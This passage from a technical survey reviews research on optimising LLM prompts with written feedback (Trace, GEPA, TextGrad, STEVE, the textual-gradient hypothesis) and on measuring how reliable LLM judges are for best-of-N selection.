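Feedback is also more useful when it includes the size of the error. *Harness as an Asset* (Zhang, 2026) contrasts the comment that a self-driving car's speed is too high with a program's report that the car needs 82 metres to stop but can see only 30. A model can estimate a suitable speed from the report, and the program rejects the estimate if it is still too high. Even so, cheap models with access to the program kept fixing one constraint and breaking another until Zhang locked the values that had already passed.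 A judge can cause the same problem by listing only what is wrong, because the editor then has no reason to leave the rest alone.

In *Dynamic Adaptation of the LLM Context for Generating Routines with Coupled Semantics* (2026), removing structured diagnostic feedback from a program-writing loop lowered results on all four test problems, by 11 to 31%. No other component mattered as much, and without the feedback the loop did little better than choosing candidates at random.

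### Trace: showing the editor what happened

Knowing how the output should change may not be enough when several steps separate it from the text that the editor can change. *Trace is the Next AutoDiff* (Cheng, Nie and Swaminathan, 2024) illustrates this with a small calculation. The editor controls x, which starts at −1. Multiplying x by −2 gives a = 2, adding 1 to a gives y = 3, and multiplying a by y gives the output, 6. The feedback is that the output should be larger. An editor that knows only x and the feedback might well raise x, which is the wrong direction. An editor that also sees the calculation can work out that it should lower x. At x = −2, a is 4, y is 5 and the output is 20.

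The software Trace records each run of a program as a graph of values and operations. It cuts the graph down to the part that connects the editable parameters to the output, and gives that part to a model as a kind of debugging report, along with the original feedback. The model then proposes new parameters, which may be prompts, code or numbers. Trace needs only one model call per update, whereas TextGrad generates new feedback at each step.

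Cheng and colleagues tested what the record contributes by hiding it. On 30 random numerical problems, with only "larger" or "smaller" as feedback, Trace matched Adam, a standard gradient-based optimiser, when the editor could see the record. Without it, the editor struggled to find the answer. Hiding the record also made results clearly worse and less stable when the editor had to write code to control a simulated robot arm.

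Trace and TextGrad did about equally well on TextGrad's own tasks, except on the graduate-level science questions, where Trace reached 59.6% and TextGrad 53.2%. Trace was much faster. On counting, for instance, it took 56 minutes and TextGrad took 143. Cheng and colleagues could not reproduce TextGrad's published figures exactly, even with its released code. They got 89.2% on counting, compared with the published 91.9%, and 72.0% on word sorting, compared with 79.8%.

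Summarising long records saves tokens, but the evidence for doing so is mixed. *MoMHa* (2026), which optimises the prompts and code around a model, reports a best accuracy on text classification of 41.0% when the editor got only scores, 34.9% with scores and a written summary, and 57.0% with the full records. The summary probably did worse because it hid which call in the chain had failed.

*Iterative Policy Refinement through Semantic Rollout Analysis* (2026) reports nearly the opposite. Total reward stayed above 839 in all four revisions when the feedback was a written analysis of each run, but fell to 415 at the second revision when it was the raw table of the run. The analysis also needed a quarter of the input tokens. With no feedback from the runs, performance collapsed. The two results are compatible if the text needs to preserve the detail that locates the fault. Summarising a chain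 of calls can lose that detail, while analysing a long table of numbers can make it easier to see.

### GEPA

Feedback drawn from such records can also be false or depend too much on a few unusual runs. *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (2026), a survey, observes that the strongest systems use written feedback to propose changes and leave the decision to a metric or a checking program. GEPA, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) introduced in *GEPA*, is a good example. It maintains a pool of candidates, each a complete set of prompts for a system that may have several steps, and repeats the following:

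1. It picks a candidate and runs it on a few training examples, recording each step's inputs, outputs and reasoning.
2. A feedback function returns a score and any text the evaluation produced, such as compiler errors or the rubric items that an answer failed.
3. A model reads the prompt, the record, the score and the text, and rewrites the prompt of one step. The steps take turns.
4. GEPA runs the new version on the same examples. If the average score rises, it tests the new version on a separate selection set and adds it to the pool.

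When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average score on the selection set. That score tends to overstate how good the candidate is.

The choice in step 1 distinguishes GEPA from a search that always edits the current best prompt. For each example in the selection set, GEPA records which candidates have the top score. It discards any candidate that another one matches or beats on every example. The remaining candidates form a Pareto front, and GEPA picks among them with a probability proportional to the number of examples on which each is top. Suppose prompt A solves questions 1, 2 and 3, and prompt B solves only 3 and 4. A has the better average, but GEPA keeps B because only B solves question 4, and picks it two times in five.

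The rewritten prompts contain specific lessons. One system has to search twice to answer a question, and its starting prompt for the second search was a single line asking for a query. GEPA's version told the model to look for what the first search had missed. For example, if the first search returned the population of a small parish but the question was about the whole region, the model should search for the region.

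Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that updates a model's weights using numerical scores. Both started from the same systems, built on the small model Qwen3 8B. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts (evaluated runs of the system), and GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051.

| Task | Start | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, questions that need several documents | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
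| HoVer, claims to check against several documents | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| PUPA, delegating tasks without revealing private details | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| IFBench, following instructions | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| AIME-2025, competition mathematics | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |

GEPA's average lead over GRPO is about six points, but nearly all of it comes from the two tasks that involve searching through documents. On the other four, the lead averages less than one point, and on AIME, GRPO scored six points higher. This makes sense if a better prompt mainly supplies missing instructions. A prompt can get a model to search for the right thing just by telling it to, but it can do less to improve the model's ability to solve a hard equation.

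The headline figure of 35 times fewer rollouts is for IFBench and counts only the 678 rollouts GEPA had used when it found its best prompt. Over full budgets, GEPA used 3 to 13 times fewer rollouts. It used most of its rollouts to test candidates, and only 79 to 737 produced feedback before it reached its best prompt.

With GPT-4.1 mini, GEPA averaged 65.2 on the same six tasks, compared with 59.1 for TextGrad, 58.7 for MIPROv2 (which optimises instructions and worked examples together), 56.3 for Trace and 53.0 for the starting prompts. About half of GEPA's improvement seems to come from rich feedback, and about half from the varied pool of candidates on its Pareto front. When Agrawal and colleagues kept the reflective rewriting but always edited the best candidate, the gain on four tasks with Qwen3 8B fell from 12.4 points to 6.1. A beam search like ProTeGi's gained 5.1 points.

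These results come from the developers themselves, and the later comparison with FlowBot, in which neither method won on every benchmark, reused their figures. The scores came from each benchmark's own metric, so the results support giving the editor detailed feedback, but they are weaker evidence when that feedback comes from a judge with nothing to check against.

### Rationale before score

A judge's explanation can influence its score if the explanation comes first, because language models write one word at a time and each word depends on those before it. An explanation written after the score can only justify it. Moving the explanation ahead of the score is easy, since it only requires reordering the fields in the output.

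Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports the effect of this change on a judge that scored the quality of 54 code repositories from 1 to 5. Over six rounds, Wahi tried to bring the judge's scores closer to the reference scores:

| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact matches | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (starting rubric) | 25 of 54 (46.3%) | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of the scores | 24 (44.4%) | 0.69 |
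| 3 | Upper limits on scores for memory leaks in server code | 25 (46.3%) | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 (44.4%) | 0.65 |
| 5 | Upper limits on scores for a similar fault in interface code | 23 (42.6%) | 0.72 |
| 6 | Explanation before score, rubric unchanged | 28 (51.9%) | 0.57 |

Four rounds of work on the rubric gained nothing, and then a change of order raised exact agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%. Wahi concludes that constraining what a judge can do works better than giving it advice. The gain is too small to support that conclusion. The last round added five matches compared with the round before, which was the worst of the six, and only three compared with the starting rubric. Suppose no repository got worse, so only five changed. If the order made no difference, all five would still change in the same direction about 6% of the time by chance. For three repositories, the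 figure is 25%. If some repositories did get worse, the evidence is weaker still.

Each round was run only once. Wahi did not properly measure how much results vary between runs, but notes that repeating an unchanged evaluation usually moved them by at most one case, which makes a gain of five more believable. The reference scores are another weakness. Senior engineers scored 15 of the repositories, and a model adjusted to match their scores scored the other 39. The judge matched 12 of the 15 scores (80%) on the repositories used for tuning, which leaves 16 matches among the other 39 (41%). The prompt may have been overfitted to the 15, or the model's reference scores may be poor, but there isn't enough data to tell which.

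Other studies suggest that the benefit depends on the judge. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested judges that gave no explanation. On difficult comparisons, weaker models such as Qwen3-30B became much less consistent, while some of the strongest, including DeepSeek-V3, stayed stable or improved slightly. In *Beyond Score Prediction*, an essay scorer trained for the task did about equally well with and without written feedback before the score (0.8043 and 0.8036). Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that reducing the reasoning effort of their ten models affected neither accuracy nor leniency. Such models already reason before they write the visible answer, so the order of the visible fields may matter less for them. Putting the explanation first is still a sensible default, but a developer shouldn't count on a gain of nine points.

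The prompt can also fix the structure of the explanation. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) compares six prompts for matching patients to clinical trials. On the development examples, the prompt that required a table with an entry for every criterion before the verdict did better than the other five, including those that required only step-by-step reasoning.

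### The prompt rewritten

For the assistant that answers from documents, an improved prompt could read:

> Check whether the answer below is faithful to the passages and follows the instructions.
>
> Question: {question}
> Instructions the answer had to follow: {instructions}
> Passages, with numbered sentences: {passages}
> Answer: {answer}
>
> 1. List the factual claims in the answer. Include any claim that information is missing. After each, give the number of the sentence that supports or contradicts it, or write "none".
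> 2. Mark each instruction as met or not met.
> 3. For each problem, quote the words concerned and say what is wrong and how the answer should change. Give the exact figure or limit if there is one. Do not rewrite the answer. If there are no problems, write "no problems".
> 4. List anything that is correct and should stay as it is.
> 5. On the last line, write FAIL if a passage contradicts a claim, if a claim has no support, or if an instruction is not met. Otherwise write PASS.

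The prompt includes the passages and instructions because a judge can't check an answer against a text it doesn't have. A developer should include only the relevant passages. The numbered sentences make each complaint easy to verify. The question adds little to error detection, but the judge needs it to suggest a useful change. The prompt omits a reference answer because many wordings would be acceptable, but a reference answer would be worth adding if every question had one correct figure.

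Point 1 addresses the answer about the second floor, whose only real claim was that the information was missing. Under the new prompt, a good report would cite the sentence with the price range, advise replacing the refusal with $100 to $300 per square foot, and end in FAIL. Under point 3, the judge gives the error, the direction and, where possible, the size. The judge can also find nothing wrong, whereas under the original prompt it had to suggest improvements even to a perfect answer. Point 4 protects the correct parts during the next edit.

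The revised prompt puts the verdict last and uses a stated rule instead of the scale from 1 to 10, whose levels the first prompt never defined. This makes the signal coarser, since an answer with one error and an answer with five both fail. An optimiser that needs to distinguish them can use the number of problems listed under point 3, although it can also exploit any fixed rule.

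## Whether written feedback behaves like a gradient

A good critique identifies the error and the direction of the change, which seems similar to what a gradient provides. In 2025, Melcer and colleagues tested whether an optimiser can rely on this similarity. They had originally planned a study that assumed it, and they estimate that work on that study used about as many tokens as the published experiments, which cost about $42,500.

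### The gradient hypothesis and its predictions

The gradient hypothesis is the claim that a language model's feedback behaves like a gradient and that the chain rule applies to it. Call the prompt θ, the answer it leads to ŷ, and the evaluation L. The first feedback call, on the answer, corresponds to ∂L/∂ŷ, the rate at which L changes with ŷ. The second, on the prompt, corresponds to

∂L/∂θ = ∂ŷ/∂θ × ∂L/∂ŷ

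The rewrite corresponds to a step of gradient descent, with α as the step size:

new θ = θ − α × ∂L/∂θ

If written feedback behaves like a gradient, the new prompt should get a better evaluation than the old one. Three further predictions follow. First, gradient descent lowers whatever loss it is given, so wrong reference answers should steer the prompt towards wrong answers and reduce accuracy on correctly labelled questions. Second, if the chain of feedback calls acts like the chain rule, replacing it with a single request for a better prompt should make the results worse. Third, a prompt optimised for many rounds on a few examples should overfit as a network does, with accuracy that keeps rising on those examples but levels off or falls on new ones.

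The prediction about the chain is the weakest, because a capable model can work through the same steps before it writes the new prompt. A tie would therefore not show that the steps are useless.

### Wrong labels, one request, a hundred steps

Melcer and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet throughout, on GPQA's science questions and two other hard sets, Web of Lies and Multistep Arithmetic. Each Web of Lies puzzle describes who accuses whom of lying, and the model must decide whether each of three characters tells the truth (yes, no or unknown). Multistep Arithmetic problems use newly defined operators.

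Each run took ten steps, with feedback on three questions per step, so it used each of 30 training questions once. In the unvalidated runs, each new prompt automatically replaced the old one, as in ordinary gradient descent. In the validated runs, the editor wrote three prompts per step, and the best one replaced the old prompt only if it scored higher on 50 validation questions. Each setting had 30 unvalidated runs but only five validated ones, because validation takes a lot of compute.

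To create wrong labels, the researchers marked the next option as correct in GPQA, made up a random answer in Web of Lies, and added a random whole number from −10 to 10 in Multistep Arithmetic. Each question kept the same wrong answer throughout, so there was something consistent to learn. The unvalidated runs gave these results:

| Change to the loop | GPQA | Web of Lies | Multistep Arithmetic |
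|---|---|---|---|
| One rewrite request instead of the chain | No significant difference | Worse (p = 0.0037) | No significant difference (p = 0.030, possibly better) |
| Wrong reference answers | No significant loss | No significant loss | No significant loss |
| No reference answers | No significant loss | Worse, with the chain (p < 0.0001) and with one request (p = 0.0022) | No significant loss |

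Here p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the change had no effect. Melcer and colleagues made several comparisons on each dataset, so they required p to be below 0.025 in the first row and 0.0125 in the other two.

On Web of Lies, a wrong answer key was better than none, probably because Claude often gave up on these puzzles and answered "unknown" for all three characters. Even a random answer usually contains a yes or a no, which is enough for the feedback model to identify giving up as a mistake.

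A non-significant result doesn't rule out a real loss. The researchers calculated that each unvalidated comparison had a 79% chance of detecting a large effect, defined as 0.8 times the standard deviation between runs. The validated comparisons had only a 12% chance, so they provide almost no evidence about the effect of wrong labels. An exploratory comparison suggests that wrong answers do more harm in the validation set. On Multistep Arithmetic, with the chain and wrong training answers, accuracy was lower when the validation answers were wrong too (p = 0.024, against a threshold of 0.025).

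Five runs per dataset continued for 100 steps, or ten passes through the training questions. Accuracy on those questions was about the same after the tenth pass as after the first. When the training labels were wrong, the loop never learned to reproduce them. Lack of room in the prompt can't explain this, because a prompt could list all 30 questions with their answers. On GPQA, one sentence telling the model to find the right option and then give the next one would reproduce most of the wrong labels. The editor evidently writes general advice instead. Melcer and colleagues suggest that recent models write an elaborate prompt at the first step, so later steps have little to add, whereas OPRO, which used older models, kept improving for many steps.

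This failure to fit the training labels is stronger evidence against the hypothesis than the tolerance of wrong labels, because training with true gradients can tolerate wrong labels too. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Qwen models trained by reinforcement learning on almost completely corrupted answers still generalised to new problems. Llama models in the same experiments earned high rewards on the corrupted answers but generalised less well, which suggests overfitting. The text loop showed no sign of fitting wrong answers.

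### A wrong critic and a better prompt

In the runs described so far, the model that wrote the feedback was given the reference answer. Melcer and colleagues also ran versions in which a language model acted as critic without being given the reference answer. It either marked each answer right or wrong or scored it from 0 to 100. A parallel loop used the reference answers to improve the critic's prompt.

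Wrong labels again caused no significant loss. On Web of Lies, the scoring critic did worse than direct feedback in unvalidated runs (p = 0.0010). It may have done better in validated runs, but the difference was not significant at the stricter threshold of 0.00625 (p = 0.0079). One of these validated runs produced an unusually good prompt, and the researchers traced where its most important part came from.

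In one batch, Claude had answered "unknown" to everything, including a puzzle about Raymond, Murphy and Sima. The critic scored that answer 0 and asserted that all three characters tell the truth, when in fact one character's truthfulness can't be determined. The first feedback call accepted the critic's claim and generalised that puzzles like these have definitive answers, so an incomplete solution is a sign to dig deeper. The second call recommended adding this to the prompt, and the editor did. Two iterations later, the instruction had become "NEVER accept 'unknown' prematurely", with the added claim that the puzzles always have definite answers.

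The claim is false, but the instruction raised accuracy because "Unknown" is rarely correct in this dataset and Claude was usually wrong when it gave that answer. The researchers tested each of the prompt's eight sections alone and then removed each in turn, and this section made a difference to accuracy. They call the effect prevalence hacking, because the prompt improves accuracy on common answers by ruling out a rare one.

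Direct feedback usually led to milder instructions, such as to try several approaches before concluding "unknown", because "unknown" is the right answer to some puzzles. This is better advice, but Claude often followed it only partly and still gave up early.

Accuracy against the reference answers did rise, so this isn't judge exploitation. The prompt benefits from the mix of answers in the dataset, and would probably do badly on puzzles where "unknown" is often correct. Overall accuracy can't reveal this, so a developer would have to read the prompt or score the "unknown" puzzles separately.

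### Working habits and lucky finds

Melcer and colleagues' explanation is that feedback mostly supplies the task's format and general working habits, such as reasoning step by step, being concise enough to stay within the length limit, and not giving up. If lessons from particular questions rarely enter the prompt, wrong labels on those questions matter little.

A preregistered study, *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (2026), found such a habit in prompts from three optimisers. The starting prompt for HotpotQA specified that the output should be only a JSON object, a structured format that programs can read, and 2.7% of outputs began with visible reasoning. The optimised prompts kept this requirement and scored higher, but the figure rose to 25.7% for TextGrad, 38.9% for GEPA and 62.2% for MIPROv2. MIPROv2 does not use written critiques of errors, so a loop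 can produce this habit without them. The habit also caused failures when outputs were limited to 200 tokens. A program could not extract an answer from 47% of MIPROv2's outputs, compared with 0.7% for the starting prompt.

*Prompt reinforcing for long-term planning of large language models* (2025) offers a further hint that feedback can be useful without depending on the label. Its optimiser receives both an external evaluation and comments on individual turns of a conversation. When the researchers flipped 20 to 60% of the external evaluations, the comments, which did not depend on them, partly made up for the noise.

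If optimisation mainly supplies habits and formats, it should help most when the model is capable of a useful habit or format but doesn't adopt it by default. In *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran six optimisers on four tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5. Of the 72 runs, 49% scored below the unoptimised prompt. But all six methods improved one task, by up to 6.8 points. That task required a structured assessment in JSON, which Haiku can produce but doesn't by default. On the other tasks, the best method gained about one point or less. None of the six was a textual-gradient method, and each had only 20 training questions, so the results show where a better prompt can help but not how much critiques contribute. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026), an observational analysis of optimised prompts, likewise attributes failures to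 systematic mismatches between the kind of edit and the kind of task.

Validation could help by rejecting harmful edits, or by giving the loop several chances per step to find a good one by luck. To separate the two, Melcer and colleagues returned to the scoring critic on Web of Lies, with 40 new unvalidated runs and 15 validated runs for each number of candidates from one to five. With one candidate per step, validation can only reject bad edits, and it gave no significant improvement (p = 0.44). With five candidates, the improvement was significant (p = 0.0014), and accuracy tended to rise with the number of candidates. On this task, at least, most of the benefit came from the extra chances to find a good prompt. Extra chances can't fully explain the results, though, because a 100-step run also has 100 chances to find a good prompt, yet those runs did not keep improving. Harmful edits may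 have undone some of their gains.

Chen (2026), in *Simplicity Goes Far*, tested a search that uses no critique. A model sees a few random examples and writes a new prompt, which the system keeps if it scores higher on validation questions. With GPT-4.1 mini, this search averaged 61.14 on six tasks, the same as GEPA, and used less than half as many rollouts. GEPA scored 6.0 points higher on HotpotQA and 4.7 higher on LiveBench-Math, while the simple search scored 5.0 higher on HoVer and 4.0 higher on PUPA. With six times the budget, the simple search improved from 59.0 to 63.7 on HotpotQA, still below GEPA's 65.0. Written feedback may matter more when a system has to locate an error among several steps, but GEPA also differs from the simple search in other ways, and each result comes from a single run.

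*SAGE* (Zhu, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) starts from Melcer and colleagues' conclusion and treats prompt optimisation as trial and error with noisy scores. In its simplest method, a model writes varied prompts from a summary of the current errors. In its most elaborate one, agents write and run code to diagnose those errors. On three benchmarks, the unoptimised model scored 67.5%, 70.7% and 63.7%, the simple method 85.5%, 77.5% and 78.0%, and the elaborate method 86.5%, 76.5% and 79.2%. Deeper diagnosis seems to add little on these tasks once the model writing the prompts can see the errors.

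### Where the content of feedback matters

Melcer and colleagues' own results don't show that feedback is dispensable. Asking Claude to rephrase the prompt, without showing it any questions, gave no significant improvement on any dataset. Asking it to improve the prompt did help on GPQA and Multistep Arithmetic. But the full feedback loop beat that request on Multistep Arithmetic, with and without validation, and on Web of Lies without it. (The appendix also lists p = 0.0045 for unvalidated GPQA runs, which would count as significant, but the main text doesn't claim a difference there.)

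The strongest evidence that the content of feedback matters comes from molecule design. Lee and colleagues had a model design molecules for six proteins, with feedback from docking calculations and chemical databases. The designs averaged 9.91 on a combined score for predicted binding and druglikeness, where higher is better. The score was 8.17 when the researchers told the model only whether its latest molecule had won, and 8.13 when they picked the best of many designs made without feedback. When they shuffled the feedback, so that the comments were about other molecules, the score fell to 7.81, which was lower than with no feedback.

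The results probably differ from those of the prompt experiments because the feedback contains different information. A docking result is a fact about one molecule that the editor couldn't guess, whereas a wrong answer to a puzzle mostly leads to advice that would suit any puzzle. Even in the docking experiments, better feedback didn't consistently produce better results. On two of the three proteins tested, shuffling a quarter of the comments hurt results more than shuffling half.

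Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *STEVE*, found that the effect of feedback also depends on whether the answer being criticised is wrong. In one of their examples, feedback on a wrong answer raised a prompt's accuracy from 74.1% to 88.9%, while feedback on a correct answer lowered it to 38.5%. A model asked to criticise a correct answer may invent a fault. But even with feedback on errors, accuracy had fallen from 88.9% to 73.2% after 12 steps without any check on the edits, and the prompt had grown to more than 1,000 tokens. A similar prompt, for general yes/no questions, told the model to define what counts as a "project", with TV shows and spinoffs among the categories, a rule that evidently came from a single training question.

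This seems to conflict with the 100-step runs, in which Melcer and colleagues saw no overfitting. But Xu and colleagues report only that test accuracy fell in this example, not that training accuracy rose, so the prompt may have become too long and fussy for GPT-3.5 to follow. Their loop also concentrated on errors, while Melcer and colleagues used every training question. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) describes a clearer case of overfitting. On competition mathematics, domain-specific additions to the prompt helped on training problems but hurt on validation problems, and the optimiser then did better by removing them.

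STEVE tries to stabilise TextGrad with two changes. It generates feedback only from errors, and it checks whether an edit breaks what used to work. At each step, the editor writes three candidates based on four failed questions. STEVE tests each candidate on those four and on 20 questions that the original prompt answered correctly, and calculates

score = improvement on the 4 − λ × loss on the 20

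The best candidate replaces the prompt if its score is above zero. The weight λ starts at 1.5 and rises by 0.1 per step. Suppose a candidate solves one of the four failed questions but breaks two of the 20. At the first step its score is 0.25 − 1.5 × 0.10 = 0.10, so it can be accepted. At the twelfth step λ is 2.6, so the same candidate scores −0.01 and is rejected.

Xu and colleagues tested the parts separately, with GPT-4o writing the feedback and GPT-3.5 answering:

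| Version | GSM8K | StrategyQA | Object counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 76.3 | 88.7 | 77.9 |
| Feedback on correct answers only | 76.5 | 86.8 | 76.1 |
| Feedback on all answers | 82.5 | 90.1 | 87.1 |
| Feedback on errors only, without the check | 84.1 | 91.5 | 92.2 |
| Complete STEVE | 86.2 | 93.2 | 95.7 |

Feedback on correct answers did not help here, but it did far less damage than in the single example. The other differences are harder to interpret. Each test set had 100 questions, so the check's contribution on GSM8K and StrategyQA is about two questions, averaged over three runs. Checking against 40 old successes instead of 20 lowered accuracy on object counting from 95.7% to 91.0%, although a larger sample should be more reliable. Some of STEVE's lead may therefore be due to chance or to well-chosen settings. The case for some kind of check is stronger, because plain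 TextGrad ended with lower accuracy than the starting prompt in five of the 30 combinations of task and feedback model in the main comparison.

Newer models can still benefit from written feedback. When GPT-5.4 wrote the feedback for GPT-5.4-mini, accuracy on a harder object-counting test rose from 18% to 44% with TextGrad and to 52% with STEVE. STEVE gained 0.3 points on a revised version of GSM8K, where the starting prompt already scored 98.0%. But *Compile as Hypothesis* (2026) reports no gains from four families of optimisers on strong reasoning models, which may already have the working habits that an optimiser would supply.

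Feedback can also miss the cause of a failure. *Reflection in the Dark* (2026) started GEPA from a defective prompt for GSM8K, and GEPA's reflections lowered accuracy from 23.81% to 13.50%. A method that generates several explanations of the errors and tests them in parallel reached 87.57% from the same prompt.

### What a practitioner can infer

The analogy is a good source of ideas for optimisers. STEVE's penalty for broken questions imitates a technique that keeps neural networks from forgetting old tasks, and *Scaling Textual Gradients via Sampling-Based Momentum*, by Ding, Hong and colleagues, adapts momentum from ordinary training. But each such technique has to be tested on text to show that it works there.

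When a capable model is editing a single prompt, one request that includes the errors is a sensible first attempt, because the chain of feedback calls had a clear advantage on only one of three datasets. Melcer and colleagues did not test multi-step systems. Their results also come from one model, and they warn that other models or prompts might behave differently.

In the unvalidated runs, the labels influenced the feedback but did not decide which prompt was kept. A judge that also selects the prompt has far more influence, so the tolerance of wrong labels in those runs does not show that an inaccurate judge is good enough. An edit can also work even if the critique behind it is wrong, so a developer who wants to know why a system fails has to check the critique separately.

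Zhang and colleagues propose a test, costing about $5, to run before paying for a long optimisation. They write 10 to 20 candidate prompts, try them on 20 held-out questions, and continue only if the best one beats the original by more than two points. The test separated their one successful task from the three failures, but they derived the rule from those same four tasks, and the best of 20 scores on so few questions can look good by chance. Whether optimisation helps can also depend on the model. On the task where all six methods helped Haiku, only one helped Amazon's Nova Lite.

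## Testing the judge before optimising against it

A trial of 10 to 20 prompts can show whether a task has room for improvement, but only if the scoring is sound. When a judge supplies the scores, developers usually check it by having people rate the same outputs and measuring how well the ratings agree. This is a reasonable check for a judge used to compare whole systems. But an optimiser has to choose between similar answers to the same request, and a judge can be poor at that even if it agrees well with people overall.

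### Why overall agreement misleads

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested GPT-5 as a judge on 5,000 user requests from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each request had four answers from Llama models. GPT-5 scored each answer on its own, from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared these scores with the reference scores supplied with the data. The correlation across all answers was 0.47, which many teams would accept, but among answers to the same request it was only 0.27.

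This second figure, the within-prompt correlation ("prompt" here means the user's request), is calculated by subtracting the judge's average score for each request from its scores for that request, doing the same with the reference scores, and correlating the results. This removes any agreement about which requests got better answers in general. Such agreement can strongly affect the overall correlation, because differences between requests made up 81% of the variance in the reference scores and 74% in GPT-5's. Suppose a judge gives 90 to all four answers to an easy request and 40 to all four answers to a hard one. If the answers to the easy request really are better, the overall correlation will be high, even though the judge's scores don't help in choosing among the four answers to either request.

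Ties make the choice harder still, because the system has to pick at random when the top answers have equal scores. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave the same score to both answers in 66.5% of the pairs of answers to the same request. In the reference scores, 16.1% of pairs were tied.

Recovery measures what all this costs. It is the share of the possible gain over random choice that the judge achieves:

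recovery = (average quality of the judge's choices − average quality of random choices) / (average quality of the best answers − average quality of random choices)

In Landesberg's example, four answers have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, and the judge gives all four the same score. Its choice is therefore random, with an expected quality of 2.97 / 4 = 0.7425, and recovery is zero. A judge that tied only the top two would have an expected quality of 0.80. That is a gain of 0.0575 over a random pick, out of a possible 0.1575, so recovery would be 37%. A judge that always chose the second-best answer would do worse than chance, with a recovery of −27%, because only the best answer is above the average.

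In the main experiment, GPT-5's recovery was 21.0% (95% interval 18.9 to 23.3%). It picked the best answer for 31.6% of requests, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Including obviously bad answers in a test set can make a weak judge look strong. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful fifth answer to each request, the overall correlation rose to 0.82 and recovery to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at telling the original four apart.

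Five other judges, tested on 500 of the requests, varied widely:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Recovery is close to the within-prompt correlation in every row. In theory the two are equal if quality and the judge's errors are normally distributed and there are no ties, so the correlation is a useful estimate of recovery. Landesberg also gives thresholds for best-of-four selection: a within-prompt correlation of 0.17 for 25% recovery, 0.42 for 50% and 0.76 for 75%. The first threshold looks too low, given that GPT-5 recovered only 21% with a correlation of 0.27. Rescaling the scores to match human ratings can't improve recovery much, because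 it leaves their order unchanged.

Most real loops draw their candidates from a single model, which makes them even more alike. Landesberg tested this case with 24 requests and GPT-4.1-mini as judge, and found an overall correlation of 0.70 and a recovery of 2.2%. The recovery figure could easily be off by a lot with so few requests, but this is the right kind of test.

A loop that optimises a prompt can tolerate a weaker judge because it averages over many requests. Suppose a new prompt produces the better answer to 60% of requests, and the judge picks the better answer in 65% of pairs, regardless of which prompt produced it. The new prompt then wins 0.6 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 53% of the comparisons. The loop needs about 1,100 requests for that win rate to be two standard errors above 50%, compared with 100 requests with a perfect judge.

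Percentage agreement can also overstate how well a judge matches people. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on three benchmarks in *Reliability without Validity*. On MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people on 84.9% of comparisons, but its Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but that can't explain all of it, because 85% agreement with three equally common labels would give a kappa of about 0.77. Much of the rest probably comes from ties, since the percentage excludes pairs that people called a tie and kappa apparently includes them. A judge that does well on one benchmark can also do badly on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, which tests whether judges can identify objectively correct answers.

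### Scoring singly or in pairs

An obvious remedy for ties is to ask the judge which of two answers is better. Landesberg did this with GPT-5 on 7,000 pairs. Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. GPT-5 could evidently distinguish between answers that it had scored equally. In 3,662 pairs, the single scores tied but the reference scores differed. For these pairs, the direct comparison nearly always produced a winner, and it was the right one 78.5% of the time.

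Both recovery figures are higher than a realistic loop would achieve, because 500 of the pairs contained an ordinary answer and a deliberately unhelpful one, and the judge got almost all of these right. Choosing between two answers is also easier than choosing among four. On 3,741 requests with four answers each, recovery rose from 20.7% to 51.3% when the judge compared answers in pairs, but almost none of the requests had all six possible comparisons, so Landesberg treats this result as exploratory.

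In two small pilots that did compare every answer with every other, single scores instead did better than comparisons. GPT-4.1-mini recovered 26.2% with single scores and 12.3% with comparisons, over 100 requests. GPT-5 recovered 79.8% with single scores and 68.6% with comparisons, over 40 requests. The comparisons used at least twice as many tokens. GPT-5's 79.8% is so far from its 21% in the main experiment that these pilots don't show which format is better for best-of-four selection, so a developer has to try both on the task at hand.

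### Repeated runs and swapped answers

A judge may also give a different verdict when it compares the same two answers again. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) repeated each of 29 comparisons 50 times with two small OpenAI judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. The answers were closely matched, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the majority verdict for the same pair. Most pairs were much more stable, but for 28% of them, more than a fifth of the verdicts went against the majority. A majority vote needed 11 runs, on average, to have a 95% chance of matching the majority verdict from all 50. Yagubyan randomised the order of the answers, so some of the disagreement may be due to order. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the MT-Bench cases.

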